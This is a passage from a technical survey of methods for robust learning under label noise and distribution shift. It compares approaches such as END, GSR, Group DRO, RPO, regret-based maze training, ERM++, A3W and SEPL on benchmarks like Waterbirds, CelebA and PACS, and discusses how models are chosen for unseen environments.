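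The paper that introduces Entropy-based Debiasing (END) proves that, for a linear model with many binary features and labels flipped at random at the same rate everywhere, wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole. Wrong labels are more common among examples with high loss. END first trains a model to be hard to mislead and slow to become confident, then trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first was most uncertain about. END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8% without noise and 81.8% with 30% of labels flipped. On CelebA it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%, while that of Just Train Twice fell from 82.2% to 15.1%.

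These are the best results against random flips in that comparison, but noise that differs between environments would again cause problems. Suppose the model can tell which environment an example comes from, and 10% of labels are wrong in one environment and 40% in the other. With END's loss function and its penalty on confidence, the best log-odds for the more likely label are four times as large in the cleaner environment. The model is then less certain throughout the noisy environment, so END would tend to copy examples from there. END also relies on the model being unsure about rare groups, but a strong enough spurious feature can make a model confidently wrong about them.

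### Checking against trusted data

A set of examples with reliable labels is the most direct kind of outside information. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use such a set to decide how much each of the other examples should count. Their method (GSR) has these steps:

1. Set aside 10% of the ordinary training data and train a network on the rest with ERM.
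2. Freeze the network except for its last layer. Split the trusted data, which have group labels, into a target set and a validation set.
3. Fit the last layer to the set-aside examples, which start with equal weights.
4. For each set-aside example, estimate how a little more weight on it would change the loss in each target group. Raise the weight if this would help the groups with high loss, and lower it if it would hurt them.
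5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 between 50 and 100 times, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The estimate in step 4 is the influence of example i on target group g:

influence = −(gradient of the loss in g)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on i)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and all the derivatives are with respect to the last layer's parameters. H is needed because the last layer is refitted after every change of weights and moves further in directions where the training loss is flat. Retraining only the last layer keeps this matrix small enough to invert. Leaving H out lowered average worst-group accuracy over four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%.

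A mislabelled example pulls the last layer away from what the target set needs, so GSR should lower its weight towards zero. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the set-aside data, worst-group accuracy dropped only slightly. In Waterbirds, nearly all the mislabelled examples from rare groups ended up with weights close to zero. Unlike Just Train Twice, GSR could distinguish them from correctly labelled examples of the same groups, which kept high weights.

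The test flipped labels only in the set-aside tenth of the training data and left the target and validation sets clean. It therefore doesn't show how well GSR works when the network has also learned its features from wrong labels.

The trusted set was also larger than the set-aside data, with 600 examples against 479 on Waterbirds and 46,231 against 20,617 on MultiNLI. That is enough trusted data to train on directly. DFR, which does this by retraining the last layer on equal numbers of trusted examples from each group, matched GSR on Waterbirds at 92.9% and beat it on CelebA by 88.3% to 87.0%. GSR did better on MultiNLI (78.5% against 74.7%) and on CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not (71.7% against 70.1%).

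Qiao and colleagues report no experiment with a corrupted trusted set, but GSR's update rule suggests that wrong labels there could quickly distort the weights. GSR multiplies each target group's importance by exp(loss/τ), as the smoother version of Group DRO does, with τ = 0.1 on Waterbirds. If wrong labels held one target group's loss at 0.6 while another's was 0.3, the ratio of the first group's importance to the second's would grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, in one step and about 400 in two. GSR would then weight the set-aside examples by how well they reproduced the mislabelled group's errors. The same errors in the validation set could hide the damage. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a limited labelling budget should go mainly to the target set.

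The trusted set needs to include the cases in question as well as have correct labels. Suppose someone verified 600 outcomes at a hospital where nobody carries the gene and used them to reweight the records from hospital B. The carriers' outcomes would contradict the trusted data just as a clerk's errors would, and GSR would reduce their weights towards zero.

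## Whether a small environment should count for more or for less

The number of examples in an environment is easy to count, but finding out how many of its labels are wrong usually takes outside information. Several methods therefore use size directly, though in opposite ways. Group DRO is often used with a correction that gives small groups more influence, while RPO gives small environments less.

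### The two rules for 100 and 10,000 examples

The correction to Group DRO comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who call it a group adjustment. It changes the objective to

minimise max [average training loss in group g + C/√n_g] over f, where the maximum is over the groups g

Here n_g is the number of examples in the group, and C is a constant that the user tunes. RPO instead sets the weight of each environment's IRM penalty in proportion to its number of examples, if noise and coverage are otherwise equal. With C = 1, the two rules give these values:

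| Rule | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | What the rule changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group adjustment | adds 0.1 to the loss | adds 0.01 to the loss | which group counts as the worst |
| RPO | relative weight of 1 | relative weight of 100 | how strongly the invariance penalty applies |

Suppose the training loss is 0.30 in the small group and 0.35 in the large one. Plain Group DRO would train on the large group because its loss is higher. The adjustment adds 0.10 to the small group's loss and 0.01 to the large group's, giving 0.40 and 0.36, so training moves to the small group. The adjusted losses are equal only when the small group's training loss is 0.09 lower than the large group's.

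RPO's ratio could be far more extreme in practice. Yu and colleagues' published training objective sums the losses within each environment instead of averaging them, then squares the derivative of the sum. If used as written, this would multiply the ratio by another 100², so the small environment's penalty would count one millionth as much as the large one's.

The two rules act on different terms, so they are not strict opposites. The group adjustment adds constants to the group losses. These constants matter only when training picks out the group with the worst loss, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that they would make no difference if training minimised the average loss. RPO's weights affect only the penalty. A single objective could therefore use both rules.

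### Poor test results or a poor estimate

The group adjustment guards against a model that does well on a small group in training but badly on it at test time. The smallest group in Waterbirds is the 56 water birds on land. When Sagawa et al. trained a network with Group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in that group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore have meant very unequal test losses.

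The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds about 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 overcorrected, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 examples, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Piratla and colleagues later tried the adjustment more widely and left it out for many datasets because tuning it did not improve results much.

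The experimenters chose C on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. A user whose validation data are as imbalanced as the training data would have only a few water birds on land for tuning C.

An environment's small size does not by itself create a gap between training and test loss. Suppose a linear model has 50 parameters, and environments of 100 and 10,000 examples share a true rule, a distribution of inputs and a noise variance of 1. If the model fits the pooled data, its training loss in both environments is about 0.01 lower than its loss on fresh outcomes for the same inputs. If the fit gives each environment half the total weight, the gap in the small one grows to about 0.4. Extra weight can therefore widen the gap it is supposed to offset. Extra weight makes more sense in Waterbirds, because the rare group contradicts the background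 rule that fits the other birds, and the network can't learn from those birds how to handle the rare group.

The effect of extra weight also varies between datasets with similar imbalances. Sagawa et al. sampled every group equally often during training, which made each example in the smallest group count about 21 times as much as under ERM in Waterbirds and 23 times as much in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% in Waterbirds but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% in MultiNLI, where the rare group seems to have received too much weight.

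RPO has a different motivation. Its theory assumes one true function for all environments, so a small environment only gives less precise information about that function. A simple calculation also leads to RPO's weights, which are proportional to the number of examples, n. The derivative in the IRM penalty is an average over examples, and if its true value is zero, its expected square is s²/n, where s² is the variance between examples. Chance alone therefore makes the expected penalty 100 times as large with 100 examples as with 10,000, and weighting by n cancels this difference exactly.

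Weights proportional to environment size can also cancel the information that IRM needs. If Colored MNIST had 100 images in the environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and 10,000 in the environment where it agrees 90% of the time, colour would agree with the label in 89.9% of the pooled data. A network that used only colour would match its confidence to that rate, and its IRMv1 penalty would be about 0.047, almost all of it from the small environment. The digit rule would have a penalty of about 0.002 from sampling error, so the evidence against colour would be visible even with 100 images. Weighting the environments in proportion to their size, while keeping the total weight the same, would reduce the penalty on the colour rule to about 0.0009.

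The RPO experiments did not test environment size separately. In the setting with one bad environment, the damaged environment kept about 73% of its images, so its size reduced its IRM weight by only about a quarter. Uneven coverage within that environment halved the remaining weight. A size ratio of 100 to 1 would be a much harsher test of the formula.

### Two examples against 998

In a test by Piratla and colleagues with groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples, Group DRO gave the two examples half of the training weight, an extreme case of a small group gaining influence. Each group's rule is a straight boundary through the origin, rotated 30 degrees from one group to the next. Two such boundaries disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The middle group's boundary is therefore wrong on 17% of inputs in each outer group, and no other boundary has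 a lower worst-group error.

Over six runs, Group DRO's worst-group loss was 0.77 (standard deviation 0.14), against 0.59 (standard deviation 0.05) for CGD. Two examples hardly constrain a boundary, since on average any boundary within a range of about 120 degrees classifies both correctly. The result therefore depends heavily on which two examples are drawn. Consistent with this, the learned weights varied about five times as much between runs with Group DRO as with CGD.

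This is weaker evidence against extra weight than it looks, because the test compares two algorithms rather than one algorithm with and without the extra weight. Ignoring the two examples would not have been ideal either, because pooling would put the boundary about halfway between those of the two large groups, where it is wrong 25% of the time in the third group. CGD counts every group's gradient equally when it chooses which group to train on, so the two examples affected that choice, but little of the training was on them.

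Results were similar with more data. In a version with digit images rotated by 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the groups had 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, and CGD reached 85.0%.

Another test had three groups of 490, 490 and 20 examples. A spurious input always matched the label in the first group, was only weakly related to it in the second, and always contradicted it in the third. Group DRO balanced the first group against the third and had a worst-group loss of 0.70, while CGD trained mostly on the second and had a loss of 0.43. The 20 examples did show that the input was spurious, but the model could learn not to rely on it from the much larger second group.

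### Rare mazes that reveal the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, rare data can deserve far more weight than their number alone would give them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was in the top left corner of nearly all the training mazes, so an agent that always went to the corner did almost as well as one that looked for the cheese. Only the few mazes with cheese elsewhere showed that the intended goal was the cheese and not the corner. The researchers use "goal misgeneralisation" to mean that an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

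The paper first proves that a high average return (the total reward, with later rewards discounted) does not rule this out. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training mazes are revealing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can lose at most α in average return, so if α is 0.01, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may still produce such a policy. Regret is the shortfall from the best return possible in a given maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable is within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the mazes, however rare the revealing ones were in training.

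The experiments used three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid:

- **Cheese in the corner.** This is the task described above.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse needs keys to open chests, which carry the reward. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting them.

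The share of revealing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the test used only revealing mazes. Ordinary training drew mazes at random. The regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, ACCEL, also edited stored mazes, for example by moving a wall or the starting point, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one.

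Ordinary training learned the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each maze, it was robust in all three tasks, even at 0.001%. At that rate, under the published settings, a run of the corner task would have drawn about 1.6 million new mazes, of which only about 16 were revealing.

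Even after 1.5 billion steps on the dish task, ordinary training was less robust at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

Sixteen mazes had such a large effect partly because a maze provides more to learn from than a labelled example does. The agent can replay it, fail in new ways and receive a correct reward each time, and ACCEL can make variants of it. Giving one labelled photograph 250 times the weight, by contrast, adds no new photographs to the training data.

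The gains depended on good estimates of regret. The best possible return is usually impossible to calculate outside a simulation, so the practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved in the maze. In the chest task, high returns rarely happened by chance in the revealing mazes, so their estimated regret was too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find that current estimates miss challenging mazes, especially in larger environments, and propose a replacement that did better in their tests.

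Choosing mazes by lowest return instead of highest regret failed completely. In the corner task, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because no policy can do better there, but it always has the lowest return, much as a group with wrong labels keeps a high loss under Group DRO.

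Abdel Sadek and colleagues also deliberately made the dish task harder by encoding the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese once. With a single encoding of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust. More importantly, they assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, though they acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward is wrong, extra training on those mazes would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

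### When extra weight pays off

How much a small environment should count depends on its size, on whether the model may have to work in similar conditions, and on whether the environment differs from the others in a way that can't be learned from their data.

Estimating a single number makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose two environments have 100 and 10,000 measurements, with noise of variance 1 in both, and their true means differ by d. The estimate gives weight w to the small environment's average and 1 − w to the large one's. If the new environment has the small one's mean, the expected squared error is lowest at

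w = (d² + 1/10,000) / (d² + 1/10,000 + 1/100)

The table gives the best weight on the small environment in three situations. The last column minimises the larger of the two possible errors.

| True difference d | New environment is like the large one | New environment is like the small one | It may be like either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
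| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the means are equal, the best weights are proportional to size, as in RPO. If the means differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the small environment's best weight rises from 1% to 50%, provided the new environment may resemble the small one. The maze experiments are an extreme version of the third column, because every test maze was of the rare kind and the two goals called for different behaviour. Waterbirds belongs in the last column because it is judged by worst-group accuracy.

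With more noise or fewer examples, d must be larger to justify giving the small environment half the weight. If the noise in that environment had a standard deviation of 3, d would have to be at least 0.3. With the original noise but two measurements instead of 100, d would have to be at least about 0.7.

We often can't tell from the data which row applies. The average of 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.1, so a true difference of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from none, but the best weight changes fiftyfold between the two cases. Even a clear difference may come from measurement error. If the small environment's instrument reads 0.3 too high, a user who took the difference for a real one would give that environment a weight of 0.9 and carry most of the error into the estimate.

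## How the methods have fared against empirical risk minimisation on real data

In a 2024 study by Qiao and Low, IRM scored 34 points higher than ERM on Colored MNIST with 25% wrong labels. However, the methods that resisted wrong labels there mostly did not do better than ERM on real photographs and text.

### Rare groups with wrong labels

Qiao and Low ran their experiments in DomainBed and, for images, used a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. For each method, they tried 20 hyperparameter settings, repeated the search three times and trained for 5,000 steps. They flipped 10% or 25% of the labels at random, at the same rate in every training environment. They tested ERM, IRM, V-REx, Group DRO and Mixup. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels and ignores environments.

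Two of the datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, have known rare groups, and the experiments used each in two forms. In the original form, each of the four groups was an environment. DomainBed balances the environments, so an image in the smallest Waterbirds group counted about 62 times as much as one in the largest. This balancing helped even ERM.

The other form, called Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, had only two environments. Each contained half of every common group, and the second had twice as many examples from the rare groups as the first. The spurious feature was therefore less reliable in the second environment. A method could use this difference, as in Colored MNIST, but the training data did not identify which examples were rare.

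The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The experimenters kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which had group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds+, clean | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA+, clean | CelebA+, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 86.7 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
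| Mixup | 79.8 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 86.9 | 61.7 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 84.9 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 87.4 | 59.2 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

(The paper's appendix assigns the CelebA results of Mixup, Group DRO and IRM to different methods. The ERM and V-REx results are the same in both places.)

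With 10% noise, V-REx beats ERM by 4.5 points on CelebA+ but trails it by 2.9 on CelebA, although the two datasets contain the same photographs. Either gap could be due to chance, since their standard errors are about 2.8 and 2.3 points. At 25% noise on CelebA+, V-REx drops from first place to last, scoring 50.0% against 55.0% for ERM and 57.0% for Group DRO.

Group information mattered more than the choice of method. On clean CelebA, ERM scored 88.1% when the groups were used as environments and 71.7% when they were not. No method gained more than 4 points over ERM on any of the four clean datasets.

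Results on text were similar. On CivilComments, Group DRO beat ERM by 2.1 points with clean labels but only matched it at 25% noise. In a two-environment version of the dataset, it went from leading by 4.1 points to trailing slightly. These results fit the earlier argument that wrong labels mislead worst-case methods, although noise narrowed the gaps between all the methods.

### How much of the drop comes from the noise

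Flipping 10% of the labels appears to lower ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 25 points, several times the gap between any two methods. This drop is surprisingly large for a network trained on more than 160,000 images. ERM dropped only 6 points when Oh and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in Waterbirds.

One possible explanation is that the labels used for scoring were also flipped. If a two-class model has a true accuracy of A percent and the test labels are flipped k times at rate η, its measured accuracy is

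50 + (A − 50)(1 − 2η)^k

Suppose the software flipped every label once per environment (four times in CelebA and twice in CelebA+) and the training noise did no harm. The next table compares the average accuracy predicted under these assumptions with ERM's published average accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and noise | Predicted | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, 10% | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| CelebA, 25% | 52.7 | 52.3 |
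| CelebA+, 10% | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| CelebA+, 25% | 60.5 | 60.3 |

On the two Waterbirds datasets, the published figures are 2 to 4 points below the predictions, possibly because noise also made the trained models somewhat worse when the training set was much smaller. On CelebA, the average accuracies of the five methods are also within a point of each other at each noise level, as expected if wrong test labels limited them all.

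This is only an inference from the numbers, because Qiao and Low say that only the training environments had noise. If it is right, ERM lost much less than 25 points on CelebA, and the measured gaps between methods there are about 40% of their true size at 10% noise and about 6% at 25% noise. Whatever the cause, worst-group accuracies at 25% noise were between 46% and 52% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, which is about chance level, so those results can't be used to rank the methods.

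### New kinds of images

The other four image datasets don't have this problem. On the photographs in PACS, for example, ERM scored 95.1% with 10% noise, which is too high for a tenth of the test labels to have been wrong. In these tests, Qiao and Low held out each environment in turn and averaged the results. They chose the settings using 20% of the held-out environment's data. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

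| Method | PACS, 10% noise | PACS, 25% | VLCS, 10% | VLCS, 25% | OfficeHome, 10% | OfficeHome, 25% | TerraIncognita, 10% | TerraIncognita, 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 82.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 62.2 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Mixup | 83.6 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.4 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 | 50.6 |
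| IRM | 80.4 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| V-REx | 81.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

IRM trails ERM in all eight columns. V-REx beats ERM in one column, by 0.4 points, and ties in another. Group DRO beats ERM in four columns, trails it in the other four, and has the same average over all eight. Mixup never does worse than ERM and averages 1.4 points more. Raising the noise from 10% to 25% lowers ERM's score by 3 to 8 points, which is more than most of the gaps between methods.

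The ranking on PACS is almost the reverse of the one on Colored MNIST. At 25% noise, Fish (77.0%), CORAL (75.9%) and Mixup (75.2%) did best on PACS, though they had done worst on Colored MNIST. IRM and its variant IB-IRM, which had done best on Colored MNIST, did worst on PACS, with 71.0% and 67.8%. A method's resistance to wrong labels on Colored MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on ordinary image collections.

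### Why the advantage disappeared

Qiao and Low offer three explanations for ERM's good results on the datasets with rare groups. The first is that pretraining and data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of each image) reduce memorisation. A pretrained network needs fewer steps to fit the task, so it has less time to memorise wrong labels. At 25% noise, ERM reproduced 35% of the flipped labels on Waterbirds+, compared with 74.5% on Colored MNIST. IRM and V-REx reproduced slightly more than ERM on Waterbirds+, at 39% and 38%, so their penalties did not reduce memorisation there. But on the original Waterbirds, ERM reproduced 58% and V-REx 48%.

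A second possibility is that the spurious feature isn't easier to learn than the invariant one. In the theory, label noise pushes ERM towards the spurious rule only if the invariant rule needs enough extra weight. Colour is much easier to recognise than a digit's shape, but in CelebA the spurious feature is gender, which may be harder to recognise than blond hair.

The third explanation is that the training environments are too alike for a penalty to detect the spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, the reliability of colour differs by 10 percentage points between the training environments. Qiao and Low put this difference at less than 2 points in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Calculated from the published group sizes, the difference is closer to 3 points in Waterbirds+, where the background is misleading in 3.4% of the first environment and 6.6% of the second. The V-REx penalty grows with the square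 of the difference in loss, so a 3-point difference in error gives a penalty about a tenth as large as a 10-point one. The signal is weaker still in CelebA+, where 1.4% of the men are blond in one environment and 2.7% in the other.

The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. If the problem is that the environments are too similar, the penalties could still help someone whose environments differ more, but if pretraining already prevents most memorisation, there is less for the penalties to fix. Qiao and Low suggest that in datasets like PACS, each training environment may have its own spurious features, so a rule that exploits all of them could be harder to learn than the invariant rule.

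### A stronger version of ERM

The comparisons above use a fairly basic ERM. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved the training procedure without adding a penalty for differences between environments. The main changes are these:

- Training continues until accuracy on held-back data from the training environments stops improving, instead of ending after a fixed number of steps.
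- A second run then uses all the training data, including the part held back in the first.
- The network starts from weights that came from a better pretraining recipe.
- The final model averages the network's weights over the course of training.

ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL, the best method in the original DomainBed comparison. Removing weight averaging lowered ERM++'s score to 65.9%, the largest loss from removing any one component. With the older pretrained weights, ERM++ still scored 67.6%.

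Other methods also add less to a stronger baseline. DiWA, which averages several separately trained networks, adds 3.8 points to ordinary ERM but 0.4 to ERM++. MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, adds 1.7 points to ERM and 0.5 to ERM++. Teterwak and colleagues took the figures for ERM and for methods built on it from earlier papers, so some of the gaps may be due to differences between laboratories.

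None of these tests added wrong labels. Two of the changes could make results worse with noisy data, because longer training leaves more time for memorisation and the second run may include wrong labels that were held out of the first.

### Two methods designed for wrong labels

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, give less weight to an image if it doesn't match the name of its recorded class. Their method, A3W, relies on CLIP, the image model trained on captions. After a short warm-up with ordinary training, it works as follows:

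1. Convert a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector with CLIP's text encoder. This is the anchor for the class.
2. Map the network's features for each image into the same space, and measure the cosine of the angle between the result and the anchor for the image's recorded label.
3. Weight each image in the batch in proportion to exp(τ × cosine). The best value of τ in the experiments was 10, so an image with a cosine of 0.8 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.5.
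4. Train on the weighted classification loss plus a term that pulls each image towards its anchor.

*Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* describes a method, SEPL, that starts from a network already trained on noisy labels. SEPL freezes this network and trains a small classifier on the output of each of several layers, because earlier layers fit the wrong labels less closely. It combines the classifiers' predictions using a 1979 algorithm for estimating how reliable different annotators are. It then removes the labels from images whose combined prediction is uncertain and continues training the small classifiers, using those images as unlabelled data.

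Both papers flipped labels at random at the same rate in every environment. Dai et al. tested 10% and 25% noise, and took the competing methods' results on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome from Qiao and Low. The SEPL paper used 25% noise in its main tests and ran all the competing methods itself, including a partial version of ERM++. The table shows the results at 25% noise, in percent.

| Method | Data used to choose the model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
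| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, from Qiao and Low | Test environment | 74.5 | 71.9 | 54.9 |
| ERM, run again for the SEPL comparison | Training environments | 76.7 | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| A3W | Test environment | 82.1 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Partial ERM++ | Training environments | 82.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| SEPL on top of ERM++ | Training environments | 83.7 | 78.7 | 67.5 |

A3W leads the copied ERM results by 4 to 10 points. But the later run of ERM beats A3W on VLCS, and partial ERM++ beats it on all three datasets without using captions or data from the test environment. (The two papers share an author, but the later one leaves A3W out of its comparison.)

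Weight averaging may explain much of A3W's lead over ERM. A3W predicts with a running average of the network's weights, and the ERM baseline does not. The full method beat ERM by 4 to 16 points on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and SVIRO (a set of computer-generated car interiors), but removing the example weights lowered its score by at most 2.4 points and removing the language anchors by at most 2.2. Dai and colleagues report no test with both removed or with averaging added to ERM, so the experiments don't show how much the anchors contribute.

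SEPL's gains over ERM++ are smaller but come from a fairer comparison. Besides the three datasets in the table, the experiments included two medical tasks with 25% noise. The first used 5,698 images of skin lesions, with four age groups as the environments. The second used 6,600 images from body scans, with three viewing directions as the environments. On the skin lesions, ERM scored 65.9%, partial ERM++ 67.2% and SEPL 69.5%. On the body scans, they scored 69.3%, 72.8% and 75.5% respectively. IRM, V-REx, Group DRO, CORAL and Mixup all scored below ERM on both tasks.

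SEPL had some advantages in these experiments. It needs an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong, and the experiments used the true rate, 25%. The experimenters also changed some details, such as how to combine the predictions, from one dataset to another. Much of SEPL's accuracy comes from pretraining, since it reached 71.5% on PACS, 5 points below ERM, with a network that was pretrained but not fine-tuned on the task.

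The two ERM rows in the table differ by 2 to 6 points, although both tests used the same software, network and noise rate. IRM's score on PACS differs by even more. It was 71.0% in one study, 3.5 points behind ERM, and 77.1% in the other, 0.4 points ahead. One likely reason for these differences is how each group chose its models.

### Choosing a model

Every method produces many candidate models, from different settings and different points in training. Users who know nothing about the new environment have to choose one using data from the training environments. Researchers often use data from the test environment instead, as Qiao and Low did.

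*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends the use of test data for validation. Validation on the training environments can favour models that rely on spurious features, as it did on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. The paper adds that users can often label a few examples from the new environment. That is reasonable when the new environment is known in advance, but the results then show how a method performs with access to such examples, and they may not hold for an unknown environment.

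A natural compromise is to imitate the real problem by leaving out each training environment in turn and validating on it. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this with 64 settings of an 18-layer network. Ordinary validation picked the setting with the best accuracy on held-back data from all the training environments. The alternative took the 16 best settings by that measure and picked the one with the highest score, defined as the average accuracy on the left-out environments minus the standard deviation between them. Accuracies of 80%, 80% and 80% score 80, while 90%, 85% and 68% have a higher average but score only about 72.

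Zaveri designed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others. The rule improved accuracy by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse than ordinary validation in 9 of 14 test environments. Its effect in individual environments ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. In an earlier experiment on product reviews, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 0.3 points even though the search raised the score it was designed to raise.

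Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule for choosing between models using only the training data can be right for every new environment. Suppose two candidate models disagree about some input. One possible new environment contains only that input, labelled as the first model predicts, and another contains only that input, labelled as the second predicts. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule picks the same model and is wrong in one of them. The proof leaves open whether a rule can work well for the shifts that occur in practice.

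The same study saved 51 versions of the network in each of 540 runs of ERM, IRM, V-REx, Group DRO and CORAL. In 391 of the runs, several versions had validation accuracies within half a point of the best. Choosing among these by the quality of their predicted probabilities raised test accuracy by an average of 0.2 points on the two datasets not used to design the rule, a gain that could be due to chance. Across all 540 runs, the choice lowered test accuracy by at least a point in 14% of cases. Liu and colleagues did find that the predicted probabilities were better on average in the new environments.

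Neither study added wrong labels. If label noise differs between environments, the same gain in true accuracy can raise their validation scores by different amounts. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped in one two-class environment and 40% in another, in both the training and validation data. A model with 5 points more true accuracy in both environments will score 4 points higher in the first but only 1 point higher in the second. Average validation accuracy therefore mostly reflects performance in the cleaner environment. Choosing by the worst environment mostly reflects performance in the noisy one, because no model can be expected to score above 60% there. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error in that environment is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the 1-point gain.

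### When higher accuracy in training environments means lower accuracy elsewhere

Validation on the training environments works only if models that do well there also tend to do well elsewhere. Earlier studies found this on many datasets and called it "accuracy on the line". *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can reverse this pattern.

The first test used Colored MNIST and networks trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With little label noise, networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. With more noise, the relation became negative.

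The second test used a version of a satellite image dataset in which geographic region was a spurious feature. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models with different networks and settings, some on data with 50% label noise. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive for models trained without noise. It was also positive, but weaker, for models trained with noise when early stopping or other limits kept them from fitting all the wrong labels.

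A theorem for linear classifiers shows how this can happen. As in the theory of Qiao and Low, a classifier memorises wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features, which are unrelated to the label. This does little harm in familiar data, but in a new environment those features may shift. Suppose the classifier uses k of them, with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift moves them against its prediction by at least γ on average, with random variation σ. Let C be the largest positive score it gives to any input. If C is no larger than τγk, the shift reverses each positive prediction with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

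Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ and M both 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the probability is at least 22% for 50 nuisance features and at least 99% for 100. Many small weights that barely matter in the training environments can together make an error almost certain in another environment.

In the linear simulations, OOD accuracy fell as the dataset grew, while accuracy on the training distribution rose. At a fixed noise rate, more examples mean more wrong labels to memorise. Qiao and Low had found that more data helps, probably because the nuisance features in their simulations had the same distribution in training and test.

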